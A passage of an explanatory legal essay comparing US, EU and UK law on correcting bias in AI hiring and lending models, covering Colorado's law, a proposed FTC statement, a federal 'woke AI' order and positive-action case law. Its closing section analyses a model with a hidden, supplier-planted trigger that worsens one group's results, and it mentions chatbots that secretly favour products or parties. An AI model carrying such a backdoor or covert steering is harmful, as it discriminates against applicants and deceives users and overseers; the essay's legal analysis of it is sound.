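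The state published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

At the start of December, the replacement law is due to take effect within weeks, but the April order prevents the state from enforcing it for now. xAI will probably have to amend its complaint, which challenges a law that no longer exists. No court has decided whether a state may require companies to prevent unequal results, or whether it may exempt efforts to increase diversity.

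### The FTC's proposed statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, treats the same subject as a question of deception. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. In an executive order the previous December, President Trump had called for a statement on state AI laws. The FTC reasons that users expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal may deceive them.

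The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reproduced by Compliance Alliance (2026), applies this reasoning even to companies that steer outputs to obey a state law, and names Colorado's. The FTC (2026) adds that such a law is "impliedly preempted", meaning that it gives way to federal law, where the two conflict. A company could avoid deceiving users by telling them about the steering, but according to Reed Smith (2026), the disclosure would have to be clear, conspicuous and repeated.

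EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposed statement. It argued that the statement would make the government the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, violating the First Amendment's protection of speech. EFF also argued that the FTC cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place, and that the statement is so vague that officials could use it to pressure developers.

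Other critics questioned the choice of Colorado's law as a target. Tech Policy Press noted that the original law did not expressly require companies to embed ideological bias. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the regulations in dispute had already been repealed. The FTC's text refers to the "recently revised" law, but the revision had removed the duty that supposedly made companies distort their outputs.

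The proposal also assumes that correcting for discrimination makes a system less accurate. In the hiring example, the correction made the system more accurate when group B's scores were too low. Leaving it out would then depart further from what users expect than including it.

Its central idea is more useful for hidden biases in general, and would apply equally to a chatbot that secretly favours its owner's products or a political party. It fits hiring and lending less well, because there the user who expects accuracy is the employer or bank, while the person harmed is the applicant. Comments closed on 31 July, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law, and courts could disagree.

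### Ideological neutrality in government purchases

A separate executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires language models bought by US agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites changes to the race or sex of historical figures as an example of past failures. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. A supplier can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt or evaluations, and does not normally have to reveal the model's weights.

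The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological "dogma" but does not name any conservative equivalent, so its idea of neutrality is disputed. It sets conditions only on sales to the government. But its rule on hidden preferences is similar to the FTC's, because in both, disclosure is a large part of the remedy.

### Positive action in the European Union

EU law allows some deliberate favouring of disadvantaged groups, which it calls positive action. The Court of Justice set the limits in a series of cases about jobs in the public sector:

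- In *Kalanke* (1995), the city of Bremen automatically preferred an equally qualified woman wherever women held fewer than half of the posts at that level. The Court rejected this because the priority was absolute.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from another German state, because a man could still get the job if reasons specific to him tilted the balance.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a professorship to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex.

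Under EU law, an employer may use sex to decide between candidates of roughly equal merit, after assessing them individually. Separate cut-offs for men and women usually fail both conditions, because they select people with lower scores and do so automatically. An employer might argue that the scores underestimate women and that the selected candidates are equally qualified, but it would need evidence. If it had that evidence, continuing to use the uncorrected scores could itself be indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact.

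A company also needs data on which groups people belong to in order to find a bias, but EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not in that category. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 replaced this provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

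Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a company may still use the data only when this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymous data would be inadequate. The company must also limit reuse of the data, keep them secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked for strict limits of this kind in January.

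Reweighting is easier to reconcile with a duty to delete the data than separate cut-offs are, because it needs people's ethnicity only during training, whereas separate cut-offs need it at every decision. Article 4a only permits the use of the data, and does not override the Court's limits on favouring one candidate over another.

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit models, will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These duties include protecting systems against poisoned training data.

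### Positive action in the United Kingdom

The UK's Equality Act 2010 has a similar tie-break rule. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if that candidate is as qualified as the other candidate and the preference is a proportionate way to address the disadvantage or under-representation. The employer must not have a general policy of favouring that group in recruitment or promotion.

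Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally qualified, then used positive action to choose among them. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled in favour of Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force had rejected, because the candidates were not equally qualified. Similarly, an employer could not avoid the "as qualified" rule by setting a very low pass mark for a model's scores and treating everyone above it as equal.

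Outside recruitment and promotion, the Act allows proportionate steps to reduce a group's disadvantage or meet its particular needs. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court upheld a housing charity's policy of giving its homes to Orthodox Jewish families, who had particular difficulty finding suitable housing. The Act treats disability differently from other traits, because favouring disabled people does not count as discrimination against non-disabled people.

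### An open cut-off and a hidden trigger

The table applies these rules to an employer that openly sets a lower cut-off for an under-represented group, and to a model with a hidden trigger that worsens one group's results.

| Rules | Open, lower cut-off | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| US employment law | Unlawful for test scores if based on race or sex | Disparate treatment if the employer meant it; otherwise perhaps disparate impact |
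| US Constitution (public employers) | By race, very unlikely to survive | Unlawful if the employer meant it |
| Colorado from 2027 | Notice and explanation required; other laws decide whether it is lawful | Explanation likely to be wrong or incomplete |
| FTC proposal | Disclosure may prevent deception | Probably deceptive towards the model's users |
| EU law | Usually unlawful, unless candidates are equally qualified and assessed individually | Direct discrimination |
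| UK law | Unlawful as a general recruitment policy | Direct discrimination |

The federal purchasing order would matter only if the employer were a US agency using a language model. The order might then allow a disclosed preference, but employment law would still forbid the cut-off.

The hidden trigger is unlawful under every regime, but what a victim has to prove varies. If a supplier planted it without the employer's knowledge, a US applicant may be unable to show that the employer intended to discriminate. British courts do not require a discriminatory motive. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that a council had discriminated against a man by offering free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council had only meant to help pensioners. An employer whose model applied a different standard to women might therefore be liable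 even if none of its staff knew about the trigger.

Secrecy can also shift the burden of proof. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, the Court of Justice considered a pay system in which employees could not tell how the company had set their wages. Once a woman showed that women's average pay was lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could help applicants challenge an opaque hiring model, but they would first need statistics that show a gap, and a backdoor that is rarely triggered may not produce a measurable one.

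If the trigger instead secretly raised the scores of a disadvantaged group, the applicants who lost places could bring the same kinds of claim. In Europe, the employer would also struggle to defend the preference as positive action. If nobody knew the preference was operating, the employer could not show that it had compared the candidates' merits individually.
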